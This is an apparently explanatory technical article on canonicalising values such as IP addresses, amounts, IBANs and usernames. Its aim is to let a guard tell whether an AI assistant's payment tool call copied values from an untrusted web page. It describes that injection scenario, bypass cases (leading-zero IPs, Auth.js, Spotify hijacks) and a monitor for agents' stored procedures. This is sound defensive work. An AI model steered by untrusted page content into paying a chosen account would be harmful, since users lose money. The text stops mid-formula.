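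A host name can also be written in more than one way. Punycode writes international names in ASCII with the prefix xn--, so münchen.example and xn--mnchen-3ya.example are the same host. The lowercase ASCII spelling without a final dot makes a good canonical form. The rules for encrypted web connections already use ASCII names without the dot.

Java's URL comparison looks up both host names and treats the hosts as equal if their internet addresses match. Thaler argues against this because unrelated sites can share an address, one site can have several, and the result may depend on where the lookup is made. Outsiders can also learn from the lookups which names the filter is checking.

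### Internet addresses

An IPv6 address is a 128-bit number that people write as eight groups of hexadecimal digits, with colons between them. A double colon stands for one or more groups of zeros. Kawamura and Kawashima (2010), in *A Recommendation for IPv6 Address Text Representation*, list eight spellings of a single address, including the two in the first table above. They define the canonical spelling by these rules:

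- Drop the leading zeros in each group.
- Put the double colon in place of the longest run of zero groups, or the first if two runs are equally long.
- Never use it for a single zero group.
- Write the letters a to f in lower case.

Deleting the colons from IPv6 addresses can make different addresses identical. Kawamura and Kawashima warn that staff who handle abuse reports must distinguish 2001:db8::1:0:1 from 2001:db8:1::0:1, but without colons both become 2001db8101. Colons can also be ambiguous when a port number may follow the address. In 2001:db8::1:80, the 80 may be a port or the last group of the address. Square brackets, as in [2001:db8::1]:80, show that it is a port.

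A filter works best when it compares IPv6 addresses as 128-bit numbers, so that differences in spelling don't matter, and keeps the canonical spelling for logs. IPv6 addresses that contain an IPv4 address need one further conversion. For example, ::ffff:192.0.2.1 refers to the IPv4 address 192.0.2.1, so a filter that lists the short form should also recognise the long one.

The strict notation for IPv4 addresses accepts only four decimal numbers from 0 to 255, but an older "loose" notation also allows fewer parts and other number bases. In Thaler's example, 10.0.258, 0xA000102 and 012.0x102 all mean 10.0.1.2. A leading zero marks an octal number (base 8), so 012 means ten. Thaler recommends the strict notation for new formats.

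Version 3.8 of the programming language Python introduced a flaw when its standard module for IP addresses began accepting leading zeros and ignoring them, according to Python Security's *ipaddress leading zeros in IPv4 address*. Wiz's *CVE-2021-29921*, an entry in a security company's database, gives the example 010.8.8.8, which Python read as 10.8.8.8 but programs that treat a leading zero as a sign of octal could read as 8.8.8.8. A filter could therefore approve one address while the program behind it connected to another. NVD's *CVE-2021-29921*, the US government's record of the flaw, states that attackers could in some situations bypass access control based on IP addresses.

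Two people reported the problem on 30 March 2021. Python 3.9.5 fixed it on 3 May, and Python 3.8.12 on 30 August. The fixed module rejects any address with a leading zero in one of its numbers. Reading such a number as either octal or decimal would have been wrong for some users, since some people add zeros only to line up columns.

### When the prefix is missing

Like national telephone numbers, hexadecimal strings can be ambiguous without a prefix. The prefix 0x marks the digits after it as hexadecimal, but many programs leave it out. Without it, 1250 may be the decimal number 1250 or the hexadecimal number 0x1250, which is 4688 in decimal. Letters do not always remove the ambiguity, because 12e5 is a valid hexadecimal string and also a common way to write 1,200,000.

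A program that recognises hexadecimal by its letters misses strings that contain only the digits 0 to 9. A random four-digit hexadecimal string has no letters with probability (10/16)⁴, or about 15%, and an eight-digit string with probability 2%. For the 40 digits of an Ethereum address, the probability is below one in 100 million. Checking for letters therefore works for long addresses but often fails for short codes.

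Thaler calls the general problem conflation, where one string may belong to either of two types, and describes two solutions. The first is a format that makes the types visibly different. Internet service names, for example, must contain at least one letter, so nobody can confuse them with port numbers. Requiring 0x has the same effect, since no decimal number contains an x. The second is a rule that gives one type priority, but then a string that fits both types can't be used for the other. If every unprefixed 1250 counts as decimal, the hexadecimal value must be written 0x1250.

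A filter that receives text from elsewhere cannot impose either cure on the writer, and has three remedies when a prefix is missing.

| Remedy | Where it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the prefix from the field's declared type | Fields whose type allows only one reading | A wrong declaration gives a different valid value |
| Store every admissible reading | Lookups that block on a match | Harmless values match as well |
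| Refuse the value | Lookups that allow on a match | People must retype correct values |

Restoring the prefix is best when the field's type determines it. A program can accept 40 hexadecimal digits without 0x in an Ethereum address field and add the prefix, since the digits have no other valid reading there. It must keep leading zeros, which are part of a fixed-length identifier. Python programmers sometimes remove the prefix with `lstrip("0x")`, which removes every leading 0 and x, turning 0x0012 into 12 instead of 0012.

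A declared type may still not be enough. "Telephone number" doesn't specify the country, and defaulting to the country of the user's home address would be wrong for someone who copies a hotel's number while travelling abroad.

Storing every possible reading of a number avoids guessing which one is meant. A denylist would hold both the Berlin and the Utrecht number and block calls to either. An allowlist that did the same would admit a number nobody approved, so it must require approval of every reading. This usually means refusing the call, because few people have approved both numbers. The list of readings can also be long, since a national number may be valid in dozens of countries.

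In the payment example, the defender controls the format of the tool call, so the guard can require complete forms there and refuse anything else. The guard should store every admissible reading of the numbers on a web page, because the defender can't control how they are written. Suppose the page gives a contact number beginning with 030, and the assistant adds +49, the country code for Germany, before it sends a text message. The guard then finds the number among the page's stored readings, whether or not the number is German.

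If the guard also stores a hexadecimal reading of every number on the page, short numbers can cause false matches. For example, the amount 1,250 read as hexadecimal is 4688, so an unrelated 4688 in a later call would appear to come from the page. The guard should therefore try hexadecimal readings only for fields that can hold hexadecimal values, which excludes amounts of money.

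## Number formats

The spelling of a number depends on the writer's country, the unit used and the program that prints it. Each row of the table gives two spellings that a checker must treat as equal, and the information it needs to match them.

| Difference | Equivalent spellings | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands separator | 1,250.00 and 1250.00 | The writer's separators |
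| Decimal separator | 1.250,00 in German and 1,250.00 in English | The writer's language or country |
| Trailing zeros | 1250.00 and 1250 | That the field holds a quantity |
| Exponent | 1.25e3 and 1250 | That the field holds a quantity |
| Percentage | 12.5% and 0.125 | Whether the field counts in hundredths |
| Minor currency unit | 125000 pence and 1250 pounds | The currency's number of decimal places |
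| Digits of another script | ١٢٥٠ and 1250 | The value of each digit |
| Number sent as text | "1250" and 1250 | The field's declared type |

### Separators, digits and units

English puts a comma between thousands and a point before decimals. German does the reverse, French uses a narrow space and a comma, and Swiss amounts often have an apostrophe, as in 1'250.00. Indian writers group the digits before the last three in twos, so they write 125,000 as 1,25,000. These habits are part of a locale, the set of regional conventions that a text follows.

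The locale of many numbers is clear from their separators. If both separators occur, as in 1.250,00, the last one marks the decimals, and a separator that occurs twice, as in 1.234.567, marks thousands. The difficult case is a single separator followed by exactly three digits, as in 1.234, which means a little over one to an English writer and one thousand two hundred and thirty-four to a German writer.

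The currency sometimes shows whether the point in 1.234 separates thousands or decimals. Pounds have two decimal places, so 1.234 in a field for sums in pounds almost certainly means 1,234. The Kuwaiti dinar has three, so both readings remain possible. Petrol prices in euros per litre also have three decimals, although the euro itself has two, so the guard needs the field's type as well as the currency. If the value is still ambiguous, the guard can store both readings or reject the value, depending on the lookup, as with a telephone number that lacks a country code.

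NFKC does not convert Arabic-Indic digits to ASCII, so the canonicaliser has to look up each digit's numeric value in Unicode's tables. It should reject a number that mixes scripts, because digits from different scripts can look alike. For example, the Bengali digit ৪ is a four but could easily be mistaken for an 8.

Negative numbers also vary in format. The typographic minus (U+2212) is a different character from the keyboard hyphen, and NFKC does not convert one to the other. Accountants often write a negative sum in brackets, as in (1,250.00), and a program that deletes the brackets turns a refund into a payment.

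Many payment programs count in the smallest unit of a currency, so they expect 125000 for 1,250.00 pounds. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so 1250 yen stays 1250. A canonicaliser that always divided by 100 would be wrong for the yen and the dinar. Similarly, 0.5 in a field called "rate" may mean half a percent or fifty percent, and a program can tell which only from the field's declaration.

### An exact decimal as the canonical form

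A canonicaliser can handle all these differences by reducing each number to three integers and a unit. The integers are a sign s (0 for plus, 1 for minus), a coefficient c, which holds the digits, and an exponent e, which places the decimal point. The value is

(−1)ˢ × c × 10ᵉ.

IBM's *Decimal Arithmetic Specification, version 1.70* (2009) writes these as triples, so that 7.00 is [0, 700, −2]. One value still has several triples. In Speleotrove's *Decimal Encoding Specification, version 1.01*, the example is −2.5, which can have the coefficient 25 and the exponent −1 or the coefficient 250 and the exponent −2. The algorithm therefore has to choose one of them:

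1. Read the locale and the unit from the field's declaration. For a web page, use the page's language and the currency sign beside the number.
2. Replace every digit with its ordinary equivalent, delete the thousands separators and write the decimal separator as a point. Refuse the value if anything else remains.
3. Write the number as a sign, a coefficient and an exponent.
4. Subtract 2 from the exponent if the number is a percentage. If it counts minor units, subtract the currency's number of decimal places.
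5. While the coefficient ends in a zero, remove the zero and add 1 to the exponent. If the coefficient is 0, set the sign and the exponent to 0.
6. Attach the unit, and compare the sign, coefficient, exponent and unit with the stored ones.

In the payment example, the web page gives 1,250.00 pounds. Step 3 turns this into [0, 125000, −2], and step 5 removes three zeros from the coefficient, which leaves [0, 125, 1], or 125 × 10. The next table shows the same steps for the tool call and some other spellings.

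| Source | Spelling | After step 4 | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | £1,250.00 | [0, 125000, −2] | GBP [0, 125, 1] |
| Tool call in pounds | 1250 | [0, 1250, 0] | GBP [0, 125, 1] |
| Tool call in pence | 125000 | [0, 125000, −2] | GBP [0, 125, 1] |
| German invoice | 1.250,00 GBP | [0, 125000, −2] | GBP [0, 125, 1] |
| Invoice in euros | €1,250.00 | [0, 125000, −2] | EUR [0, 125, 1] |

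The first four match, and the last differs in its unit. £125,000 becomes [0, 125, 3], so it no longer merges with £1,250.00.

Two different triples can't represent the same value after step 5. If c × 10ᵉ = d × 10ᶠ and e is larger than f, then d = c × 10ᵉ⁻ᶠ, so d ends in a zero, which step 5 would have removed. The conversion is also idempotent, since no zeros remain for a second pass to remove.

Step 2 has to account for the whole string. JavaScript's `parseFloat` stops at the first character it cannot parse, so it reads 1,250.00 as 1 without an error. A guard that used it would treat 1,250.00 as equal to every other amount from 1,000.00 to 1,999.99 written with a comma.

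Ready-made functions for step 5 can also give wrong results. IBM's reduce operation strips trailing zeros, turning 120.00 into 1.2E+2, but it first rounds the number to the working precision. With the nine-digit precision in IBM's examples, 1234567890.12 and 1234567890.34 both become 1.23456789E+9. Reduce also keeps the sign of a zero, so −0 and 0 remain different. IBM's compare operation has neither problem and treats 2.1 and 2.10 as equal, but it works on pairs, so it doesn't produce a key for an index.

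A canonicaliser should strip the zeros itself or set the precision above the longest number it accepts. It also needs limits on input length and on the exponent. The eight characters 1.4e9999 stand for a number of ten thousand digits, and a program that writes such numbers out in full could run out of memory.

This applies only to fields declared as quantities. Version 1.10 of a program usually comes nine releases after version 1.1, but as decimals the two are equal. Sort codes and postcodes can begin with a zero that a numeric conversion would drop.

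### What binary floating point loses

Many programs convert a number to a double, a 64-bit binary format, as soon as they read it. A double has 53 binary digits of precision, so it can hold every integer up to 2⁵³, which is 9007199254740992. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, it can hold only even integers. The next integer, 9007199254740993, lies halfway between two doubles, and the standard rounding rule picks 9007199254740992. A guard that compares doubles therefore treats the two integers as equal.

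The gaps between doubles widen as the numbers grow. Near 9223372036854775807, the largest signed 64-bit integer, neighbouring doubles are 1,024 apart, so about a thousand consecutive transaction numbers share one double. Even small amounts of cryptocurrency can exceed the 2⁵³ limit. Ethereum software, for example, counts in units of 10⁻¹⁸ ether, so a hundredth of an ether is 10¹⁶ units.

Speleotrove's *General Decimal Arithmetic* advises against binary floating point for financial data because it cannot represent many decimal values exactly. A filter that only compares household bills would still rarely make a mistake, because any two different decimals of at most 15 significant digits give different doubles, while 1250.00 and 1250 give the same one. Errors appear once a program calculates with the amounts. For example, 4.35 × 100 in doubles gives 434.99999999999994, so a program that converts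 pounds to pence and drops the fraction gets 434, and a filter looking for 435 misses the bill. Exact decimals avoid this error because the conversion only changes the exponent.

### How the JSON Canonicalization Scheme writes numbers

JSON's grammar removes some of the ambiguity, since it allows only a point as the decimal separator and has no thousands separator, so [1,250] is a list of two numbers. But 1250, 1250.00 and 1.25e3 are all legal ways to write the same number, so two programs can send the same data as different bytes. This is a problem for digital signatures, which fail if a single byte changes.

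Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form for this purpose, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It removes the whitespace between items, sorts the field names and gives every number one spelling, which is the one JavaScript would print. Docs.rs' *reliakit-json 0.2.2*, the documentation of a library that implements the scheme, describes this as the shortest form that reads back as the same double. Some results, mostly from Rundgren and colleagues' own samples, are:

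| Number in the input | JCS output |
|---|---|
| 4.50 | 4.5 |
| 2e-3 | 0.002 |
| 1E30 | 1e+30 |
| −0 | 0 |
| 333333333.33333329 | 333333333.3333333 |
| 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 |
| 295147905179352825856 (2⁶⁸) | 295147905179352830000 |

The first four rows are spelling changes that preserve the value. In the fifth and sixth, the conversion to a double has lost a digit. In the last row the double is exact, but its shortest spelling fills the final places with zeros, so someone who reads the output as a plain integer gets a different number. Rundgren and colleagues recommend keeping true integers between −9007199254740991 and 9007199254740991. The upper limit is one less than 2⁵³, which is sensible because a double holding 9007199254740992 could have come from 9007199254740993. Some programs keep all the digits of a large integer, so a guard and an executor can get different values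 from the same input.

JCS gives each JSON number one spelling but sometimes loses digits. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require a JSON string for numbers that don't fit a double, such as 64-bit integers, and for money, because binary arithmetic rounds it. A string preserves every digit, but JCS doesn't change the content of strings, so "1250.00" and "1250" produce different output. A guard that compares amounts still has to run the decimal algorithm on them.

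A filter that converts numbers to a canonical form should do so on a copy. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, an object stores a large integer as the string "055". If the parser converts the string to a number while reading it and the canonicaliser then prints that number, the output has "55", and a signature computed over the original no longer verifies.

Language models send numbers as text too, even where the tool does not ask for it. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for training and testing models on tool calls, allows for this by counting "40.7128" and 40.7128 as equal. For ordinary strings, it ignores case, punctuation and spaces. A canonicaliser should try to read a numeric field as a number before cleaning it as text, because removing the punctuation first would turn a latitude of 40.7128 into 407128.

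### Why a tolerance has no canonical form

Some checkers treat two numbers as equal when they are close, for example to allow for rounding. Suppose a checker matches amounts that differ by at most 0.1. Then 100.00 matches 100.09, and 100.09 matches 100.18, but 100.00 does not match 100.18, because they differ by 0.18.

No canonicaliser n can reproduce this rule. It would need n(100.00) = n(100.09) and n(100.09) = n(100.18), so n(100.00) would equal n(100.18), but the rule does not match those two amounts. Further steps of 0.09 link 100.00 to arbitrarily large amounts, so a function that gave every pair of close amounts the same form would give all amounts the same form.

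Rounding produces a canonical form, but it can separate amounts that are nearly equal. IBM calls the operation quantize, and with a step of 0.1 it turns 2.17 into 2.2. At the same step, 100.04 becomes 100.0 and 100.06 becomes 100.1, although they differ by only 0.02. Yet 99.95 and 100.04, which differ by 0.09, both become 100.0. If the amounts are evenly distributed, two that differ by d round to different values with probability d/w, where w is the step, so a pair 0.02 apart is separated one time in five.

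A guard that needs a tolerance can use the buckets as an index. If the buckets are as wide as the tolerance, every amount close enough to match lies in the same bucket or an adjacent one. The guard checks all three buckets and calculates the actual differences. This is still fast, but each result holds only for the pair compared, so the guard cannot assume that two amounts match each other because both match a third.

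Tolerances are common in the scoring of AI benchmarks, where they do little harm. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang et al., 2026) tests how well AI systems find and combine scientific information. Some of its tasks ask for a table, and a second language model marks the cells against the correct ones. Under its instructions, the marking model accepts a number that differs from the correct one by at most 10⁻⁶ in absolute terms or 10⁻³ (one part in a thousand) in relative terms. It also accepts 0.25 for 25% if the number is clearly in percentage format, and allows unit conversions only when they are unambiguous.

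A tolerance of 0.1% is reasonable for grading, because a system that copied a slightly rounded figure found the right source, and wrongly treating two figures as equal at worst earns an undeserved mark. On a payment of 1,250.00 pounds, the same rule would accept any amount from 1,248.75 to 1,251.25, which is 251 different sums. On the eight-digit account number 31926819, it would accept about 32,000 numbers on either side, most of which could belong to other people.

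Relative differences may depend on the direction of the comparison. The amounts 10,000.00 and 10,010.01 differ by 10.01, which is more than a thousandth of the first and less than a thousandth of the second. With a tolerance of one thousandth, whether they match depends on which one the checker divides by.

Text similarity scores have the same weakness as numerical tolerances, since A can resemble B and B resemble C when A and C have little in common. Liang and colleagues report a strict score, which requires equality after their conversions, and a flexible one, which also accepts arguments whose wording overlaps enough with the reference. On tasks that need a single call, about 27% of their trained model's calls are correct by the strict score and 49% by the flexible one. A guard that used the flexible rule would accept many calls that the strict rule rejects, and the score does not identify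 which of them are harmless.

If a user is willing to pay slightly more or less than 1,250 pounds, for instance because an exchange rate may move, the guard should record a range, such as "at most 1,260 pounds". It should compare every payment with the limit the user approved, because comparing each payment with the last accepted one would let the amount drift upwards in small steps, as in the chain from 100.00 to 100.18. Neither a range nor an exact match detects a sum that somebody has split or calculated from other sums.

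### Chance matches of short numbers

Even a perfect canonical form for amounts allows false matches, because short numbers can coincide by chance. Suppose the text an assistant has read contains 40 distinct whole amounts between 1 and 100. If a later tool call contains an unrelated amount drawn uniformly at random from the same range, the probability that it matches one of the 40 is 40%. With k distinct values in the text and N possible values, the false match rate is k/N.

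If a call has three unrelated amounts of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Longer numbers are far less likely to match by chance. British bank accounts have a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number, which allow 10¹⁴ combinations. If the text contains 40 accounts, an unrelated one drawn uniformly at random would match with probability 4 × 10⁻¹³. An IBAN's check digits don't lower this probability, since they are calculated from the rest of the number.

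How strongly a match suggests that an amount came from the web page depends on how often amounts from elsewhere also match. Suppose a guard starts with a 50% probability that the page supplied the amount. An amount from the page always matches, and one from elsewhere matches 40% of the time, so a match raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71%. A starting probability of 10% would rise to only 22%. With an account number, which almost never matches by chance, a match would make it practically certain in both cases that the page supplied it.

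Real prices cluster on values such as 10, 50 and 9.99, and a text about a bill is likely to contain the same few round sums as an unrelated bill, so the true rate for money is probably higher than k/N. Storing extra readings of each number raises the rate further. A guard that stores every number on the page as both pounds and pence searches up to twice as many values, which can double the rate.

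Attaching the unit lowers the rate of false matches. Suppose only six of the 40 numbers on a page are sums in pounds, and the rest are other figures such as page counts, quantities and percentages. An unrelated sum drawn evenly from 1 to 100 pounds then matches 6% of the time. The amount and the account usually appear together on an invoice, so requiring both to match in the same part of the page lowers the rate further.

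At the 40% rate, a guard that blocks amounts found in untrusted text would wrongly refuse two out of five unrelated payments. A guard that allows amounts found in trusted text would let through two out of five amounts that the user never mentioned, which is the dangerous error. In the payment example, a guard can reasonably use the account number to decide whether the web page chose the payee. A matching amount in the user's request is weak evidence that the user chose it, so the guard should show the user the amount before it pays.

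## Building a canonicaliser that is safe to rely on

Converting case, separators and number formats protects a payment only if a program does the conversions in the right order and then uses the result. Suppose a web form sends the specimen account number as `gb82%C2%A0west%C2%A01234%C2%A05698%C2%A07654%C2%A032`, where each `%C2%A0` is a percent-encoded no-break space. The table shows the number at each of six steps.

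| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode once | Undoes the percent-encoding | gb82 west 1234 5698 7654 32, with no-break spaces |
| 2. Normalise characters | Applies NFKC | The same text with ordinary spaces |
| 3. Parse by field type | Reads the text as an IBAN | Country gb, check digits 82, account west12345698765432 |
| 4. Produce the canonical form | Joins the parts in capitals | GB82WEST12345698765432 |
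| 5. Validate | Checks the length and the remainder, then looks the account up in its lists | 22 characters, remainder 1, not on the denylist |
| 6. Use that form | Sends it to the payment program | GB82WEST12345698765432 |

If the program applied NFKC before decoding, the no-break spaces would remain, because they would still be percent-encoded as ASCII, which NFKC never changes. A parser that expects ordinary spaces would then reject a correct account number.

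A few checks have to run before step 5 because a conversion would destroy what they examine, such as an Ethereum address's checksum or the superscripts in an amount.

Step 6 is easy to overlook. If the guard approves GB82WEST12345698765432 but passes on the original text, the payment program has to parse that text again and may arrive at a different account.

### Validating too early

A check that runs before canonicalisation can miss input that becomes invalid during the conversion, a weakness MITRE catalogues as CWE-180. MITRE's example is a Java program that should return only paths inside the folder /safe_dir/. It checks that the path begins with that name and then resolves it. The path /safe_dir/../ passes the check, but two dots mean the folder above, so it resolves to /, the top folder of the disk. The corrected program resolves the path first and checks the result.

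Even the corrected program has a small gap, because it resolves the path twice, once for the check and again to return it. Java's function follows links on the disk, so if somebody changes a link between the two calls, the program returns a path it never checked. It should store the first result and return that.

*IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a rule in the CERT coding standard for Java from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, requires the same order for Unicode text. In its faulty example, a program searches a string for angle brackets, which can introduce code into a web page, and then applies NFKC. The search misses Unicode's small variants of the brackets, and NFKC turns them into ordinary ones. The corrected example applies NFKC before searching.

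In July 2026 the developers of Auth.js, a library that websites use to sign people in, disclosed a mistake of this kind. Auth.js can email a user a one-time link instead of asking for a password. According to GitLab's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-7rqj-j65f-68wh* (2026), the library checked the email address before normalising it. An address could therefore pass the check for exactly one @ while containing another character that NFKC converts to @. A mail program that normalised the address later would find two @ signs and could deliver the link to the wrong person.

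OSV's *CVE-2026-73420* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the flaw with a severity score of 9.1 (critical). Someone who knew a user's email address could sign in as that user, but only on sites that used the library's built-in check together with a mail program that normalises addresses. The repaired versions apply NFKC before the check.

The faulty check came from an earlier repair. In 2022 the library's developers fixed another flaw by normalising the email address "before accessing it anywhere else", according to GitLab, but their normalisation did not include NFKC. Running the canonicaliser first is not enough if a later program applies a conversion that the canonicaliser lacks.

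### Decoding twice

MITRE's *CWE-174* covers programs that decode the same input twice. Suppose a shop has a discount code SAVE%20, in which the percent sign is part of the code. A browser that sends it in a web address encodes the percent sign as %25, which gives SAVE%2520. Decoding once restores SAVE%20, but decoding again turns %20 into a space and produces a different code.

The second decoding can also defeat a check that runs between the two decodings, because the text changes after the program has approved it. In October 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE published an example involving Hono, a framework for building websites. Hono's router matched paths in encoded form, and its file server decoded them once too often, so some requests reached files without passing the sign-in check that protected them.

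A program should undo each layer of encoding that the sender added, and nothing more. The format usually determines the number of layers. Many web frameworks decode a parameter before they pass it to the application, so a programmer who decodes it again decodes it once too often without noticing. Decoding until nothing changes would merge the literal value SAVE%20 with SAVE followed by a space.

Decoding is therefore not idempotent, so it should happen where the value enters the system. Steps 2 to 4 can be idempotent, and together they form the canonicaliser that other parts of the system may call again.

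### Spotify's colliding usernames

Spotify described in 2013 what happened when its canonicaliser was not idempotent. Spotify allows Unicode usernames and keeps two versions of each. The "verbatim" username is what the user typed, and Spotify uses the "canonical" one to check whether a name is taken. BigBird and bigbird share the canonical name bigbird, so only one of them can be registered.

Spotify converted usernames to canonical form with a library function that followed a published standard and was supposed to be idempotent. A user reported on Spotify's forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. This was possible because some names needed two passes. The function converted ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, in raised capitals, to BIGBIRD on the first pass and BIGBIRD to bigbird on the second.

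Registration applied the function once, and no existing account had the resulting name, BIGBIRD. One step of the password reset applied the function again, which turned BIGBIRD into bigbird. The new password therefore replaced the one on the existing account bigbird, and whoever requested the reset could log in to it. Each step would have been correct if applying the function a second time had changed nothing.

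The standard covered only the characters in Unicode 3.2, which did not yet include the raised capitals. Under version 2.4 of the Python programming language, the library raised an error for newer characters. Under version 2.5, it returned a wrong result instead, because a module it depended on had changed. Upgrading Python introduced the flaw, although nobody at Spotify had changed the canonicaliser.

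Spotify's first repair accepted a new username only if it equalled its own canonical form, which was safe but excluded ordinary names such as BigBird. The final repair ran the old function, n, twice on each name x and refused the name if the two results differed. Two passes are enough because if n(n(x)) = n(x), any further pass gives the same result.

A canonicaliser can also refuse characters that its own version of Unicode does not define. According to CMU SEI, Java 6 uses Unicode 4.0 and Java 8 uses Unicode 6.2. NFKC leaves undefined characters unchanged, so a guard running on Java 6 could pass text that a program running on Java 8 would convert into something else.

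### Matching rules that are fair for grading

Many scorers for AI benchmarks deliberately treat different values as equal. For the flexible score in their tool-call benchmark, Liang and colleagues count two strings as a match if their ROUGE-L similarity is at least 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

Accepting similar strings, like accepting numbers within a tolerance, is fair for grading but unsafe for approving payments. "Pay 1250 pounds to Anna Weiss" and "Pay 1250 pounds to Anna Reiss" share five of their six words, so their similarity is 0.83 and the scorer would accept one for the other. Even the strict score ignores punctuation in ordinary strings, so it would treat ann.lee@example.com and annlee@example.com as the same address, though on many mail servers they belong to different people.

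### Address poisoning

People also make false merges when they compare only part of a value. Most Ethereum wallets show only the first and last few digits of an address. In a scam called address poisoning, a thief creates an address whose ends match those of an address the victim has paid before. The thief then arranges a tiny, empty or fake transfer so that the new address appears in the victim's transaction history, and waits for the victim to copy it.

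Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, searched for such transfers between November 2022 and May 2025. They counted an address as a look-alike if it shared at least the first three and last three digits with the genuine one. They found about 56.4 million attempts, two thirds of which used fake tokens. Only about one in 17 million (16⁶) pairs of unrelated addresses match in those six positions, so chance probably explains few of the matches.

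Dau and colleagues also found that victims had sent about $166 million to look-alike addresses in 4,209 transfers. Only about one attempt in 13,000 succeeded, but in May 2024 one victim sent tokens worth about $70 million to an address that shared the first four and last six digits of the intended one. The victim had probably been careful, since a small transfer, possibly a test, had gone to the correct address a few minutes before the look-alike appeared.

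Shortening an address to its first four and last four digits works like a canonicaliser that falsely merges different addresses. The other 32 digits can take any value, so 16³² addresses, or about 3 × 10³⁸, share each shortened form. A guard should compare all 40 digits with the address book and show the user the whole address when it asks for approval.

### A broad form for blocking and a narrow one for allowing

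The right width for a canonical form follows from what the guard does on a match, as in the table of four lookups. Write x ~ y when the payment program treats x and y as the same value. In a lookup that blocks on a match, the dangerous error is a missed variant. Its canonicaliser b should therefore satisfy

x ~ y implies b(x) = b(y).

It may merge other values as well, at the price of some wrong refusals. In a lookup that allows on a match, the dangerous error is a false merge, so its canonicaliser a should satisfy

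a(x) = a(y) implies x ~ y.

A perfect canonicaliser meets both conditions, but the designer often cannot know exactly which spellings the payment program treats as equal. It is then safer to have two functions, such as these:

| Value | Broad form, for a denylist | Narrow form, for an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Fold the case of the whole address | Fold the case of the domain only |
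| Payee's name | Apply NFKC_Casefold | Apply NFC |
| Ethereum address | Keep the 40 digits and ignore the network | Keep the 40 digits and the network |
| Telephone number without a country code | Store every possible international number | Refuse the number |
| Python package name | Lower-case the name and delete hyphens, periods and underscores | Apply the package index's own rule |

The two conditions imply that if a(x) = a(y), then b(x) = b(y). A programmer can test this without knowing which values are the same. If the allowlist merges Mark@macchiato.com with mark@macchiato.com and the denylist keeps them apart, one of the two functions must be wrong. Computing the broad form from the narrow one guarantees the property, because equal narrow forms then give equal broad forms.

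A denylist that uses too narrow a canonical form can let blocked items through, as a JupyterLab flaw disclosed in July 2026 shows. JupyterLab, a browser-based program for working with code and data, lets administrators block particular extensions. Its blocklist treated jupyterlab-git and JupyterLab.Git as two packages, but PyPI, the public index of Python packages, treats them as one, so users could install blocked extensions. The advisory, which a vulnerability database lists under MITRE's CWE-180, rates the flaw as moderate. The flaw mattered only where administrators relied on the blocklist and had closed the other ways of installing packages.

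The broad form is only for lookups. The payment program should receive the exact canonical form, because a form that has lost the network or the dots may no longer identify anyone.

### Repairing or refusing

When a value isn't in the expected format, the program can convert it or refuse it. MITRE's advice on CWE-174 permits both, and so does the Auth.js advisory. Sites that could not upgrade Auth.js at once could apply NFKC and then require a single @, or they could refuse every address with non-ASCII characters if their users did not need such addresses.

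A canonicaliser can reasonably repair a value when the field's type allows only one reading, as with the spaces in an IBAN. If two readings are possible, as with an IPv4 address that has a leading zero, refusing is safer, because a wrongly repaired value will look as valid as the intended one. Refusing causes little trouble in a tool call, because the guard can return an error message that names the required format and the language model can try again. It causes much more trouble for people whose names or addresses the rule excludes, which is why Spotify considered an ASCII-only alphabet unattractive for a global service.

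Repairing a string by deleting part of it can recreate the part that was deleted. Suppose a program removes the label "acct:" wherever it finds it. Removing the label from acacct:ct: joins the characters on either side to form acct: again. The program could repeat the deletion until nothing changes, but a string with one label inside another is unlikely to be a genuine account number, so refusing it is simpler.

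The program should keep the raw value beside the canonical one, so that reviewers can see it and the program can recompute canonical forms when the rules change. Spotify used canonical usernames in various databases, so changing the conversion in a way that altered existing names would have been difficult. It could still identify the few hijacked accounts, because the accounts that thieves had registered had incorrect canonical names.

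For the payment example, a useful record might contain:

- the raw text, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32
- the canonical form, GB82WEST12345698765432
- the field type, IBAN
- the version of the rules and of Unicode that produced the canonical form.

If a program keeps both the raw and canonical versions, some part of it may use the raw one by mistake. Many programming languages allow the two to have different types, so a payment function that requires a canonical account number will not accept a raw string.

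### A test suite

A canonicaliser needs tests for each way it can fail. The simplest test checks that applying the function twice gives the same result as applying it once, or n(n(x)) = n(x). Unicode has about 160,000 assigned characters, so a computer can test each one individually in seconds. This would have caught Spotify's problem, since the raised letter ᴮ becomes B on the first pass and b on the second. Longer strings still need random tests, because adjacent characters can interact.

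Next come pairs that must match and pairs that must not:

| Field | Must match | Must not match |
|---|---|---|
| IBAN | GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 and gb82west12345698765432 | Two accounts that differ in one digit |
| Amount in pounds | 1,250.00 and 1250 | 1,250.00 and 125,000 |
| Software version | v1.10 and 1.10 | 1.10 and 1.1 |
| IPv6 address | 2001:db8:0:0:1:0:0:1 and 2001:db8::1:0:0:1 | 2001:db8::1:0:1 and 2001:db8:1::0:1 |
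| Ethereum address | The same address with and without its checksum capitals | Two addresses that share their first and last digits |

The pairs that must not match should be hard ones, since almost any function gives two random strings different outputs. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* applies this idea when testing its monitor for AI agents' stored procedures. Its benchmark has 281 pairs in which a change should raise an alarm and 599 in which it shouldn't. The 599 include 300 documents that differ only in formatting and 250 in which a value has changed harmlessly, such as a version number in a comment. A monitor that reacted to every change would do well on the 281 pairs and badly on the 599.

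Human reviewers checked 176 of the benchmark's pairs and corrected 14, but no correction changed whether a pair should raise an alarm. Some of the corrections concerned how values were written in the pairs, so test pairs for a canonicaliser are also worth checking by hand.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless pairs, but this does not prove that its error rate is zero. With no errors in n tests, the upper end of the usual 95% interval (Wilson's) is

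3.84/(n + 3.84),

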